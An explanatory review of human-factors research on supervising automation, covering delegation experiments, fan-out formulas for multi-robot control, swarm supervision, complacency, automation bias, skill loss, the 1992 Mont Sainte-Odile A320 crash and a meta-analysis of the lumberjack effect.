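The case for operator control assumes that operators can tell when they need help. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) reports an experiment in which people looked and listened for targets, and either chose among four levels of automation or worked at an assigned level. They performed better at an assigned level. People who were worse at controlling their attention chose higher levels, which suggests they had some insight into their own needs, but not enough for the choice to improve their performance. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that letting people choose how much the display explained about the automation made their use of it no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

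*Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test, three experiments with 1,506 people. Participants classified 100 images, for example by picking the right breed of dog from ten options. In one condition, they could hand any image to an image-recognition program. They knew how accurate the program was, and they earned the same for a correct answer whether they or the program gave it.

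| Who classified the images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72% |
| People, who could delegate to the program | 74% |
| The program alone | 77% |
| The program, which could delegate to people | 87% |

People could have scored 77% by delegating every image, but they kept most of them, including many they got wrong. The program passed an image to a person whenever its confidence score fell below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. Fügener and colleagues calculated the 87% afterwards by pairing the program with people who had classified all the images.

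People delegated sensibly on the easier images. They handed over about 2% of the images that everybody got right unaided, and about 18% of those that seven people in ten got right. On harder images, the rate stayed at about 18% however hard the image was. People delegated the images that looked hard to them, but some hard images looked easy.

In the second experiment, some participants received feedback on their first 50 answers, which had no significant effect on how much they later delegated or how accurate they were. In the third, Fügener and colleagues advised one group to keep an image only if they were certain of the answer. That group delegated 34% of the images, compared with 13% without the advice, but accuracy rose only from 75% to 77%, which was not significant. For another group, the software applied the rule automatically, using the certainty that people reported, and accuracy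 reached 78%. A fixed rule like this can't do much when people are certain of a wrong answer, because it lets them keep the image.

Unlike operators in supervisory control, participants had nothing else to attend to and never saw the program's answers, so they could not check or correct them. The program also had the advantage of being tested on images from the same database as its training material, and its confidence might have been a worse guide on unfamiliar images. Still, participants had plenty of time and a financial incentive to delegate well, and a busy operator probably would not judge their own limits any better.

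More recent work suggests the mistakes may follow a pattern. People tend to think they are better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) propose in *Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams* that difficulty therefore influences how much people use automation. If they are right, people would keep too many easy tasks and rely too much on automation for hard ones. To discourage overreliance, they also suggest aids that make a task seem easier. These could backfire on tasks like the deceptive images, which people already thought were easier than they were.

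Practice may help more than advice. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had people study ship movements with help from a machine-learning aid. During training, participants had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid heavily. When they could later choose for themselves, they did less of both, but still performed better than in trials without the aid. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the aid, which might have helped untrained people just as much.

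The automation can also take over part of the judgement by signalling when it is uncertain. Feigh and colleagues describe a naval system that classifies routine targets itself and switches to manual control when it has trouble identifying one. The operator then doesn't have to guess which targets the system will have trouble with. But a system like this hands over control only when it detects a difficulty, so the operator still has to catch the targets it misidentifies without detecting a problem.

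## How many machines can one person supervise?

An operator who has to catch such mistakes can watch only so many machines. *Fan-out* is the number of machines that one operator can keep working effectively at once. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, define the two quantities behind most estimates of it:

- **Neglect time** is how long a machine can work without attention, on average, before its expected performance falls below an acceptable level.
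- **Interaction time** is how long the operator needs to take in the machine's situation, decide what it should do and give the order. It includes any switch cost from turning to a new problem.

Suppose a robot works acceptably for 60 seconds on its own, and the operator needs 15 seconds to redirect it. After redirecting the first robot, the operator has 60 seconds before it needs help again. That is enough time to redirect four others, so the operator can manage five robots in all:

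*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5.*

Doubling the neglect time would raise fan-out to nine, and so would halving the interaction time.

Designers use this calculation to plan experiments. *FleetScape* (2026) describes a mixed-reality system for supervising inspection drones. The operator launches recharged drones, replans routes, and takes manual control after a collision warning or a loss of GPS. In pilot studies, each drone needed one of these interventions about every 263 seconds, and manual control took about 38 seconds. If every intervention took that long, one person could handle about seven drones (263 ÷ 38, because the 263 seconds include the intervention). The designers chose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for their main study.

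The formula gives an upper bound. With five robots, the operator in the example is busy every second and can never be late. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Each robot in the example takes up 20% of the operator's time, so three robots would stay under that limit and four would exceed it.

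### Why machines wait

The basic formula works only if the robots need help one after another. If three stop at the same moment, the second has to wait 15 seconds and the third 30. A robot may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula. With an average wait of 10 seconds per interaction, the example becomes:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 60 ÷ (15 + 10) + 1 = 3.4.*

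The operator can now manage three robots instead of five.

This version may give too low a figure when most of the waiting comes from queues. It counts waiting as time lost to the operator, which is reasonable when the operator has overlooked a problem and is doing nothing useful. But when robots are queueing, the operator is busy with another robot, and the formula has already counted that work.

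In Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, most of it did not. Twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones followed preplanned routes, and the operator replanned them as targets and threats changed. Each participant used one of four scheduling displays:

- a table;
- a timeline;
- a timeline with advice on avoiding busy periods;
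- a timeline with automation that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Problems operators had not noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. For example, some participants forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. Accounting for waiting in the harder sessions lowered the predicted capacity by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others. People who received advice about busy periods became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

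Only three people used each display, so the comparison between displays is weak. The researchers also inferred that someone had missed a problem if they were not doing anything else at the time, so they would have miscounted a participant who was thinking about the problem without touching the controls.

Alerts can shorten this kind of waiting. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) had 16 people guide a simulated robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. They sometimes steered the robot and sometimes set waypoints and let it find its own way. It occasionally got stuck. Without an alert, people took significantly longer to notice that the robot had stopped when it was following waypoints than when they were steering it. With a sound and a flashing icon, this difference disappeared.

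Queues can form even when the operator has plenty of spare time on average. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning to handle objects, estimates by extrapolating from measurements of a single robot that ten robots would keep one operator busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. The paper notes that these averages put no limit on how many robots might call at once or how long they would wait.

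### How well the formulas predict

Crandall and Cummings wanted to predict how a large team would perform from measurements of a smaller one. They sorted the necessary measures into three classes:

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction efficiency | How well the operator and one robot work together | Interaction time |
| Neglect efficiency | How well a robot works while the operator ignores it | Neglect time |
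| Attention allocation efficiency | How well the operator divides attention between robots | How often the operator helps the right robot |

The first two classes also include measures of how well the robot performs, because times alone can be misleading. Two robots may have the same neglect time of 60 seconds, yet one may work at full speed for the whole minute while the other steadily slows down.

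To test the measures, Crandall and Cummings had 12 people, mostly students, direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. Each team had eight minutes to fetch objects from an unfamiliar maze. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying something in a camera image. At the end, the maze "blew up", and each robot still inside reduced the score by one object.

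Teams collected more objects as they grew from two robots to six, but not beyond that. Participants with six or eight robots also lost more robots in the maze than those with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six. The larger teams collected only about three more objects than teams of two, but they also fetched objects from deeper in the maze.

As team size grew, interaction time hardly changed but neglect time rose sharply. With two robots, people had time to adjust routes, so they interrupted robots that could have carried on alone. With eight, they left the robots alone for longer and sent them farther away. Neglect time therefore depends partly on how busy the operator is, although in the formula it is a fixed property of the machine.

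As a result, the basic formula predicted a higher fan-out the more robots the participants had when the researchers measured them. Its predictions fell in the right range only when the measurements came from teams of six or eight robots, which is of little help to a designer who has tested only two robots. The version with waiting time gave more consistent predictions, but they were too low, perhaps partly because it counts queueing twice. A computer simulation using measures from all three classes predicted the results fairly well, though its predictions were slightly pessimistic and were less accurate for team sizes far from the one measured.

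As the team grew, participants also became worse at choosing which robot to help. The researchers estimated this by comparing participants' choices with a nearly ideal strategy. Faster controls would not solve this problem, because an operator could still choose the wrong robot.

Other experiments have found different limits. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites a study by Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, the same number at which RoboFlag's flexible interfaces lost their advantage. But the paper also reports tasks that seem to have no such plateau. A fan-out figure therefore means very little without a description of the task.

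Fan-out can also be high when supervision is poor. If the operator in the first example approved each robot's next step without looking, interaction time might fall from 15 seconds to 5, and fan-out would rise from 5 to 13. A drone that photographs the wrong building without stopping may also appear to have a long neglect time, because nothing prompts the operator to intervene.

### Giving one order to several machines

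The formulas so far assume that the operator serves machines one at a time. Nobody could have directed the 200 simulated searchers in Hardin and Goodrich's experiment that way. With a play, the operator can give one order to a whole group, and fan-out is then the number of groups one person can supervise.

Suppose the operator divides the robots into groups of five, and an order to a group takes 20 seconds instead of the 15 for a single robot. If each group can work for 60 seconds on its own, the operator can manage four groups, or 20 robots. But if each robot has problems at random, about once a minute on average, a group of five will have its first problem after an average of 12 seconds. If one robot's problem stops the whole group, grouping no longer lets the operator manage more robots.

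| Arrangement | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate robots | 60 s | 15 s | 5 robots |
| Groups of five that handle their own problems | 60 s | 20 s | 4 groups, or 20 robots |
| Groups of five that stop when one robot has a problem | 12 s | 20 s | 1.6, so one group of 5 robots |

The benefit of grouping machines depends on what the group does when one fails. A group that can send a replacement needs less of the operator's attention, but the operator may not learn of the failure unless the software reports it.

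People sometimes adopt group management without being told to. In another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 23 people guided three robots to goals that kept appearing around a maze. The researchers expected them to serve each robot in turn. But in the most complex mazes, people who had to steer at least two of the robots by hand couldn't attend to all three in time, so they spread the robots out, sent whichever one was near a goal and ignored distant goals. They finished sooner than predicted by a model that assumed they would take turns.

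Machines may also have to coordinate, which the formula for separate machines does not cover. In a third experiment, 11 people used three robots to tag opponents, which required two robots to be close to the same opponent at once. More autonomy tended to help individual robots stay near opponents, but did not necessarily make them work better as a team.

### An agent between the operator and the robots

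RoboLeader, a software agent from the US Army Research Laboratory, coordinated a team of ground robots so that the operator could deal with one subordinate instead of several. *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and Qu, 2011) summarizes the agent's first experiment, in which people directed four or eight simulated robots. With the agent's help, they completed missions in about 13% less time but did not detect significantly more targets. They found fewer targets and reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four.

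For a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 28 people four robots with which to corner a slow-moving truck in a simulated city. The participants also had to watch video from all four robots and mark armed insurgents. RoboLeader planned the chase in four steps:

1. It identified the street junctions from which robots could approach the truck or block its escape.
2. It calculated a route from every robot to every junction.
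3. It assigned the robot with the shortest route first, then the next closest, until every robot had a destination.
4. It repeated the calculation as the truck moved.

The participants tried four ways of sharing this work.

| Who planned the robots' movements | Participants who cornered the truck |
|---|---|
| The participant set every waypoint | 63% |
| The participant chose destinations and RoboLeader found routes | 96% |
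| The same, with a display showing how well the plan was working | 86% |
| RoboLeader proposed destinations and routes, which the participant could change or reject | 86% |

On average, 89% succeeded with help, compared with 63% without it. The gap between 96% and 86% is only about three people, so it is poor evidence about how much of the planning RoboLeader should do. The most automated arrangement did best on a separate score for how well the robots blocked the truck's escape routes. The truck moved at only about 3 miles per hour, which made the chase fairly easy. Chen and colleagues suggest RoboLeader might have helped more with a faster target.

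Workload ratings averaged 58 with help and 64 without it. However, participants marked between 61% and 64% of the insurgents under every arrangement, and their situation awareness did not improve. RoboLeader did much of the driving, but participants still had to watch four videos. The number of robots that one person can direct may therefore be larger than the number whose cameras they can watch properly.

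In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) tested what happens when the agent RoboLeader makes mistakes. Participants had more trouble finding a safe route when RoboLeader left out information than when it gave incorrect warnings. One likely reason is that operators can check a false warning, but a missing one leaves a dangerous road looking safe. Participants' ability to control their attention also affected how well they handled several tasks at once, especially communication and watching gauges.

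### One commander and a hundred robots

A DARPA programme called OFFSET tested much larger teams outside the laboratory. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 at a US Army urban training site. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed small drones and ground robots through a mock town that the commander couldn't see directly. The robots searched for printed tags representing, for example, enemy fighters, explosives and intelligence.

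The commander could start parts of a prewritten mission plan or order a "tactic", such as surveying a building. For each tactic, the commander could name individual vehicles or a group, or let the software choose suitable vehicles nearby. The robots planned their own routes, tried to get around blockages and returned to the launch area when their batteries ran low. All this let them work longer without attention.

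The figure of 100 robots needs some explanation. On the day official visitors watched, one commander sent out 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The team later added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but not all at once. The shift with the most physical vehicles, 140, had two commanders. Other people replaced batteries, maintained the network and watched for safety hazards. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another team in the programme, lists five human roles in running its swarm, including a "swarm health engineer".

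Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, on a scale that counted 60 or more as overload. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Software used these signals to estimate mental, physical, speech and listening load, then combined those estimates with a value for visual load. Over 12 shifts, about 3% of the workload estimates (377 of 12,181) indicated overload. Overload occurred in eight of the shifts, and the longest spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The share rose to 16% while the visitors were watching.

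These percentages are uncertain. The headset had no eye tracker, so the value for visual load came from an earlier model of one person supervising one aircraft. Watching a swarm is a very visual job, so the estimates may have missed some overload. Stress can also raise heart rate and breathing, which probably made the estimates of physical load too high at times. Some estimates came from periods when network faults kept the swarm on the ground, which lowers the overall share of overload.

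Both commanders had helped build the system, and each used it for several hours a week. They agreed that selecting vehicles individually was hard work. One felt "red lined" when the software could no longer be trusted to choose vehicles. It would mix real drones with simulated ones, and launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. Without automatic selection, a large group again required many separate decisions.

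Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots. They base this on workload estimates and completed missions, which do not show how many failures the commanders missed. The tags also made recognition unusually easy, and the researchers acknowledge that less reliable recognition or live video might increase the workload.

Supervision also depended on a working data link. During one shift, communication faults left the displayed positions at least half a minute out of date, and a commander described the team as "flying blind". On a windy day later in the exercise, some drones began falling almost immediately after launch, while the commander's display received no data from them. Other team members wanted them recalled, but the commander could not give the order until the data returned, and began recalling them about six minutes after launch.

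## Why do people supervise worse after handing work over?

The swarm commander lacked the data needed to recall the falling drones. Supervisors also miss failures that are clearly visible on a working display, including some they would have caught while doing the task by hand. They may check the automation too rarely, lose track of the situation, get out of practice, or wait for the machine to alert them. Sometimes they have also given the machine an order that doesn't mean what they intended. These problems often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

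### Checking too little

Complacency means checking automation less often than its real reliability warrants. NASA's incident reporting system used the word to classify aircraft incidents before any experiment had shown how complacency affects performance. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first such evidence in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people fly a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants tracked a moving target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored for system faults. The software missed some faults, which the participants had to catch themselves.

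The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the faults it missed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment, with 24 participants. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the software caught a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on while the needle of a gauge drifted away from the centre, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. The software missed 2 of the 16 faults at high reliability and 7 at low reliability.

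People whose software varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Detection rates stayed low among people whose software had constant reliability, and whether that reliability was high or low made no significant difference. This is surprising, because people have good reason to monitor software that misses 7 faults in 16. But the high- and low-reliability groups each had only a handful of people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between them.

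The researchers' explanation draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first use it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. Changing reliability keeps the view from settling. In the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the software caught no faults. People whose software had kept a constant reliability then improved, but they still caught fewer faults than people whose software had varied in reliability.

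The effect depended on competing tasks. When participants in the 1993 experiments only had to watch for faults, they detected them very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. An earlier simulation of air traffic monitoring had also found no loss of detection when a computer helped the person look for conflicts between aircraft. The dullness of watching a machine therefore does not explain the effect alone. This is a problem for delegation because people hand over a task largely to free themselves for other tasks, so a supervisor nearly always has something else to do.

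Dullness may still matter when failures are rare. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) draws on older vigilance studies to argue that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. The complacency experiments did not test that claim, because faults occurred more than once a minute. Bainbridge adds that making operators write down readings does not guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

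It is harder to establish whether the participants were complacent. In the 1992 version, the experimenters told them to focus on tracking and fuel because software was handling the gauges, but also that the software was unreliable and needed supervision. A participant who looked at the gauges only occasionally was therefore partly following instructions. The researchers also counted the faults people caught but did not measure how often they looked. However, the groups with constant and changing reliability had the same tasks, so the instructions alone cannot explain the difference between them.

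More checking can make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse when a computer helped them. They still made all the decisions themselves, and checking the computer's decisions added to their workload.

### Losing track of the situation

The *out-of-the-loop performance problem* is the difficulty operators of automated systems have in taking over when the automation fails. An operator can look at every gauge and still not understand what is going on. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the problem with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies an expert's rules, helped people make decisions and then failed.

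They compared five arrangements:

- the person worked without help;
- the system recommended an action and the person decided;
- the system acted if the person consented;
- the system acted unless the person vetoed it;
- the system did everything.

In Miller's terms, these are roughly None, Recommend, Approval, Override and Full authority. After the failure, people who had been working with the automation took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. The amount of awareness they lost depended considerably on how much control they had kept.

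Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. People who work out a route must compare alternatives and consider what could go wrong. If they only see the finished route, they may know where it goes without knowing why it avoids a particular road. The experiment does not show whether low awareness caused the slow decisions or merely accompanied them. But skills have little time to fade during a laboratory task, so the results suggest that people can have trouble taking over long before they get out of practice.

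Bainbridge had described much the same problem in process control. Experienced operators keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have already made from a plant's readings, more than the readings themselves. This knowledge takes time to build up, so manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from an automatic controller within seconds has no such preparation and must act on very little information.

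Automation can also hide the trend that would have warned the operator. If a valve is slowly sticking, a controller may keep opening it further, so the flow looks normal until the valve can open no more. The operator then has to take over a process that is already out of control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than decline gradually, although older lists of human and machine abilities had counted gradual decline as a human advantage.

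Short periods of automation may do little harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 18 people alternated between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes in which software took over one of three tasks. When they returned to manual control, they performed about as well as six others who had received no automation. But the changeover was planned and did not follow a failure, so it was a much easier test than recovering from one. People also did not follow the automation closely. Afterwards, they reported noticing half of its errors in tracking, 40% in watching the gauges and 25% in managing fuel.

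### Losing the skill

Over months and years, supervisors can also lose the ability to do the work they have handed over, which is the best-known part of Bainbridge's argument. An experienced process operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again. An expert who has spent a long time watching automation may control the plant like a beginner.

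Losing manual skill also makes faults harder to diagnose. If the output swings after the operator takes over, the cause could be the original fault or the operator's own clumsy correction. Operators who no longer trust their skill have to wait to see the effect of each action, then correct their mistakes. This adds work during an emergency, when the plant is probably behaving abnormally and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

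People also lose knowledge of a task after handing it over. According to Bainbridge, people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. She reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would never acquire those skills. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

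Bainbridge's paper presents an argument, not an experiment. The comparison between experienced and inexperienced operators shows what a lack of skill looks like, but not how fast an expert would lose skill or how much practice would prevent that. Simulator studies of delegation provide little evidence on either question, because most of their participants learned the manual and automated tasks on the same day.

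A delegation interface lets its users practice, since they can choose to do a task by hand. Some operators do so without encouragement. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. She connects this with the value people place on skill, both for their standing among colleagues and for the confidence that they could take over if they had to. But an operator with six drones and a good set of plays has little reason to steer a drone by hand, and may be too busy.

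### Waiting for the machine's cue

Many automated systems alert the operator when something needs attention. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on such prompts instead of looking for other information. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system gave no prompt (an error of omission) or to follow a wrong prompt that other evidence contradicts (an error of commission).

Linda Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, which reports a series of studies for NASA, separated omission errors from ordinary inattention by testing the same events with and without an aid. Eighty students did cockpit-like tasks in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce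 6 and gave the wrong instruction for another 6. The experimenter told participants that the aid could make both kinds of mistake but that all the other instruments were always right.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Answered correctly, of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
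| Answered correctly, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for people without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (The report's abstract says that people with the aid were 65% accurate on the unannounced events. The averages imply 59%, and 65% is in fact the share of wrong instructions that people followed.)

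Even so, people did better overall with the aid, and the table probably understates its benefit. The averages for the group without the aid add up only if that group received full marks on all six events where the aided group got a wrong instruction. They probably didn't earn those marks, since they got about 18% of the ordinary events wrong. An organization that looked only at overall performance would be right to install the aid, but its staff would then miss many more of the events the aid overlooks.

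On average, the participants estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. People can therefore rely heavily on a machine they underestimate, which suggests that telling them about its faults may not be enough. The aid also did not seem to free much of their attention, since they tracked the target no better than people without the aid and found the work just as hard.

The results don't show whether people who followed a wrong instruction had failed to look at the gauges or had looked and believed the aid anyway. Bainbridge gives a reason why deferring can seem sensible. Designers often install automation because it makes better decisions than the operator, so it is odd to ask the operator to judge those decisions. If the computer is faster and takes more factors into account, nobody can check its reasoning in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the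 result looks acceptable.

Omission errors are the more troubling kind for delegation interfaces, because an operator who gets used to progress reports like those Dudek and Schulte proposed may assume all is well when the system reports nothing.

### An order that means something else

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while descending to Strasbourg airport, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Commission of Investigation described the last minutes closely in its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), but could not establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast.

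The pilots could set the autopilot's descent by vertical speed in one mode or by flight-path angle in the other. The captain had correctly worked out that the approach required an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at normal approach speed means descending at about 800 feet per minute. But in vertical-speed mode, the digits "33" ordered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at that rate, and the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical-speed mode.

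No recorder had captured what the control panel displayed, so the commission tested possible explanations against the surviving data. It kept three.

| Possible explanation | The commission's judgement |
|---|---|
| The crew believed the autopilot was in angle mode, because they had forgotten to change the mode or had pressed the wrong button | Quite probable |
| The crew meant to use vertical-speed mode, but set "33" because it was the figure from the briefing | Quite probable |
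| A faulty button or a corrupted value gave the autopilot a different order from the one the crew had set | Very improbable |

The first explanation is *mode confusion*, in which a person believes the automation is in a different mode from the one it is actually in. The second is a slip in entering a number. People often cite Strasbourg as a proven example of mode confusion, but the commission did not conclude that mode confusion had occurred.

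Whichever of the three explanations is right, the crew also failed to notice the result during the minute or so between the start of the descent and the impact. The vertical speed indicator was at the end of its scale and had turned amber. The nose was unusually low and the aircraft was speeding up. The captain noticed the speed and extended the airbrakes, but nothing on the voice recording suggests that either pilot asked why the aircraft was accelerating. The airline's procedure required the crew to check their height at 9 and 7 nautical miles from the radio beacon. They did not call out the check at 9 miles, where they were already about 550 feet too low, and they hit the mountain before reaching 7.

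Both pilots were concentrating on the aircraft's horizontal position. The controller's radar guidance had not lined them up with the approach, so they had to correct their course, lower the wheels and flaps, and start the descent in a short time. In the commission's account, they left the vertical path entirely to the automation. They had little experience of the A320 (162 hours for the captain and 61 for the co-pilot) and communicated very little with each other. The aircraft had no system to warn them that the ground was close.

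This delegation took very little effort, since turning one knob set the whole descent. The autopilot followed its setting exactly, and the order was well within the aircraft's abilities, so a feasibility check would have found nothing wrong. Miller's requirements for delegation include a shared language, and here one short expression had two meanings. A named play would remove some of this ambiguity, but it would still need values such as a height or a place, and an operator can enter a valid value by mistake.

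### When no play fits

These problems could all affect someone who works with plays. Plays had proved useful in the situations designers made them for, but Miller and colleagues wanted to know whether using them left people less prepared for other situations. They called such a situation a *non-optimal play environment*, or NOPE. Their taxonomy starts with two basic cases, one where the operator has no play for what needs doing and one where the only available plays fit poorly.

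People may supervise worse after handing work over because of complacency, the expectation that there is a play for everything, loss of training, or automation bias. Suppose a convoy splits in two and the operator's only tracking play follows a single group of vehicles. A complacent operator may not notice that half the convoy has gone. An operator who expects a play for everything may search the menu while the vehicles drive away. Someone who has trained mostly with plays may be slow to steer a second drone by hand. Someone prone to automation bias may accept whichever half the software selects.

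Having no play for a situation is probably safer than having one that fits poorly, because the operator can hardly avoid noticing that a play is missing. A poorly fitting play still starts, the drone still moves, and the display may show good progress.

Tyler Shaw, Miller and colleagues tested part of this in 2010 with people who supervised three simulated drones. The interfaces offered different levels of delegation, from manual control up to high-level plays. During the mission, an unexpected event that the plays did not suit required the operator to take manual control. Operators with the most powerful plays responded fastest, as long as they could also return to manual control, whereas they should have responded last if plays make people slow to step in. They also performed better on the rest of the mission.

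This encouraging result agrees with the RoboFlag results on mixing plays with manual control. The plays may have left operators with enough spare attention to notice the event. But one surprise in a laboratory mission is a limited test. The participants had practised manual control recently, so the experiment could not reveal the loss of skill that Bainbridge describes. An event that plainly calls for manual control is also easier to recognize than a play that runs smoothly towards the wrong result. The finding is evidence against the idea that plays always make operators slow to take over, but it is weak evidence about operators who have relied on plays for a year.

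### The interface or the amount of work?

To prevent these failures, a designer can change the interface or hand over less work. Misread orders depend mostly on the interface. The Strasbourg crew could have delegated the same descent with a control panel that made the units obvious. The Commission of Investigation recommended changing the panel in this way and also showing the target value on the main flight display, where pilots look to see what the aircraft is doing.

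Automation bias also depends heavily on the interface. In Skitka's experiment, the aid only detected events and suggested responses, and participants pressed every button themselves. This is a low level of automation by the usual measures, since the person decides and acts, but participants still made many errors of omission. Leaving the final action to a person therefore does not guarantee that they will notice when to act.

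Complacency fits neither category well. In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, everyone handed over the same task through the same display, but how well they detected automation failures depended on whether the automation's reliability varied and on what else they had to do. A designer could therefore make supervision worse without changing the automation, just by giving the operator another task.

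Loss of skill depends mainly on how much work people hand over and for how long. A better display may help operators understand a fault, but it won't give them practice in correcting one.

How much operators lose track of the situation also depends on how much they hand over, and especially on whether they still make decisions. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets. In one version, the computer also fired the weapon, while in the other the pilot made the firing decision. Pilots who made this decision responded faster on a separate monitoring task, even though they had more to do. Making the decision may have kept them involved, but faster responses on another task are only indirect evidence that they understood the targeting better.

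In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. A later meta-analysis examined whether the harm to supervision grows as the degree of automation rises. In a delegation interface, the level of automation can change from one order to the next, so an operator may understand one drone's route well because they planned it, but know almost nothing about the route of the drone beside it.

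## Does more automation always make failures harder to catch?

Many human-factors researchers believe that as the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but performance after a failure gets worse. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) give the example of software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but do more damage when it fails.

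The usual explanation is that people who do less of the work check it less and know less about it. If the effect is general, an operator with a delegation interface loses some protection against failure each time they delegate more. If it occurs only with certain tasks or failures, the operator needs to know which ones.

### Combining 18 experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the claim in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers could not average them in the usual way. They used ranks instead:

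1. They ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment. Manual work got rank 0. The rank rose when the automation had more authority within a stage, or when it extended to a later stage.
2. They ranked the results. Two conditions got different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant, and otherwise they tied.
3. They calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order).
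4. They averaged tau across the experiments and tested whether the average differed from zero.

Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and only the highest gives significantly better performance. The automation ranks are 1, 2 and 3. The lower two degrees tie on performance, so the performance ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and tau is 0.82.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p |
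|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Routine performance on other tasks | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Manual performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |

Every average is in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. The tests were one-tailed, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, leaving only routine performance below the usual limit of 0.05. Results also varied between experiments. Workload rose with more automation in two of them, and awareness improved in one of those two and in one other.

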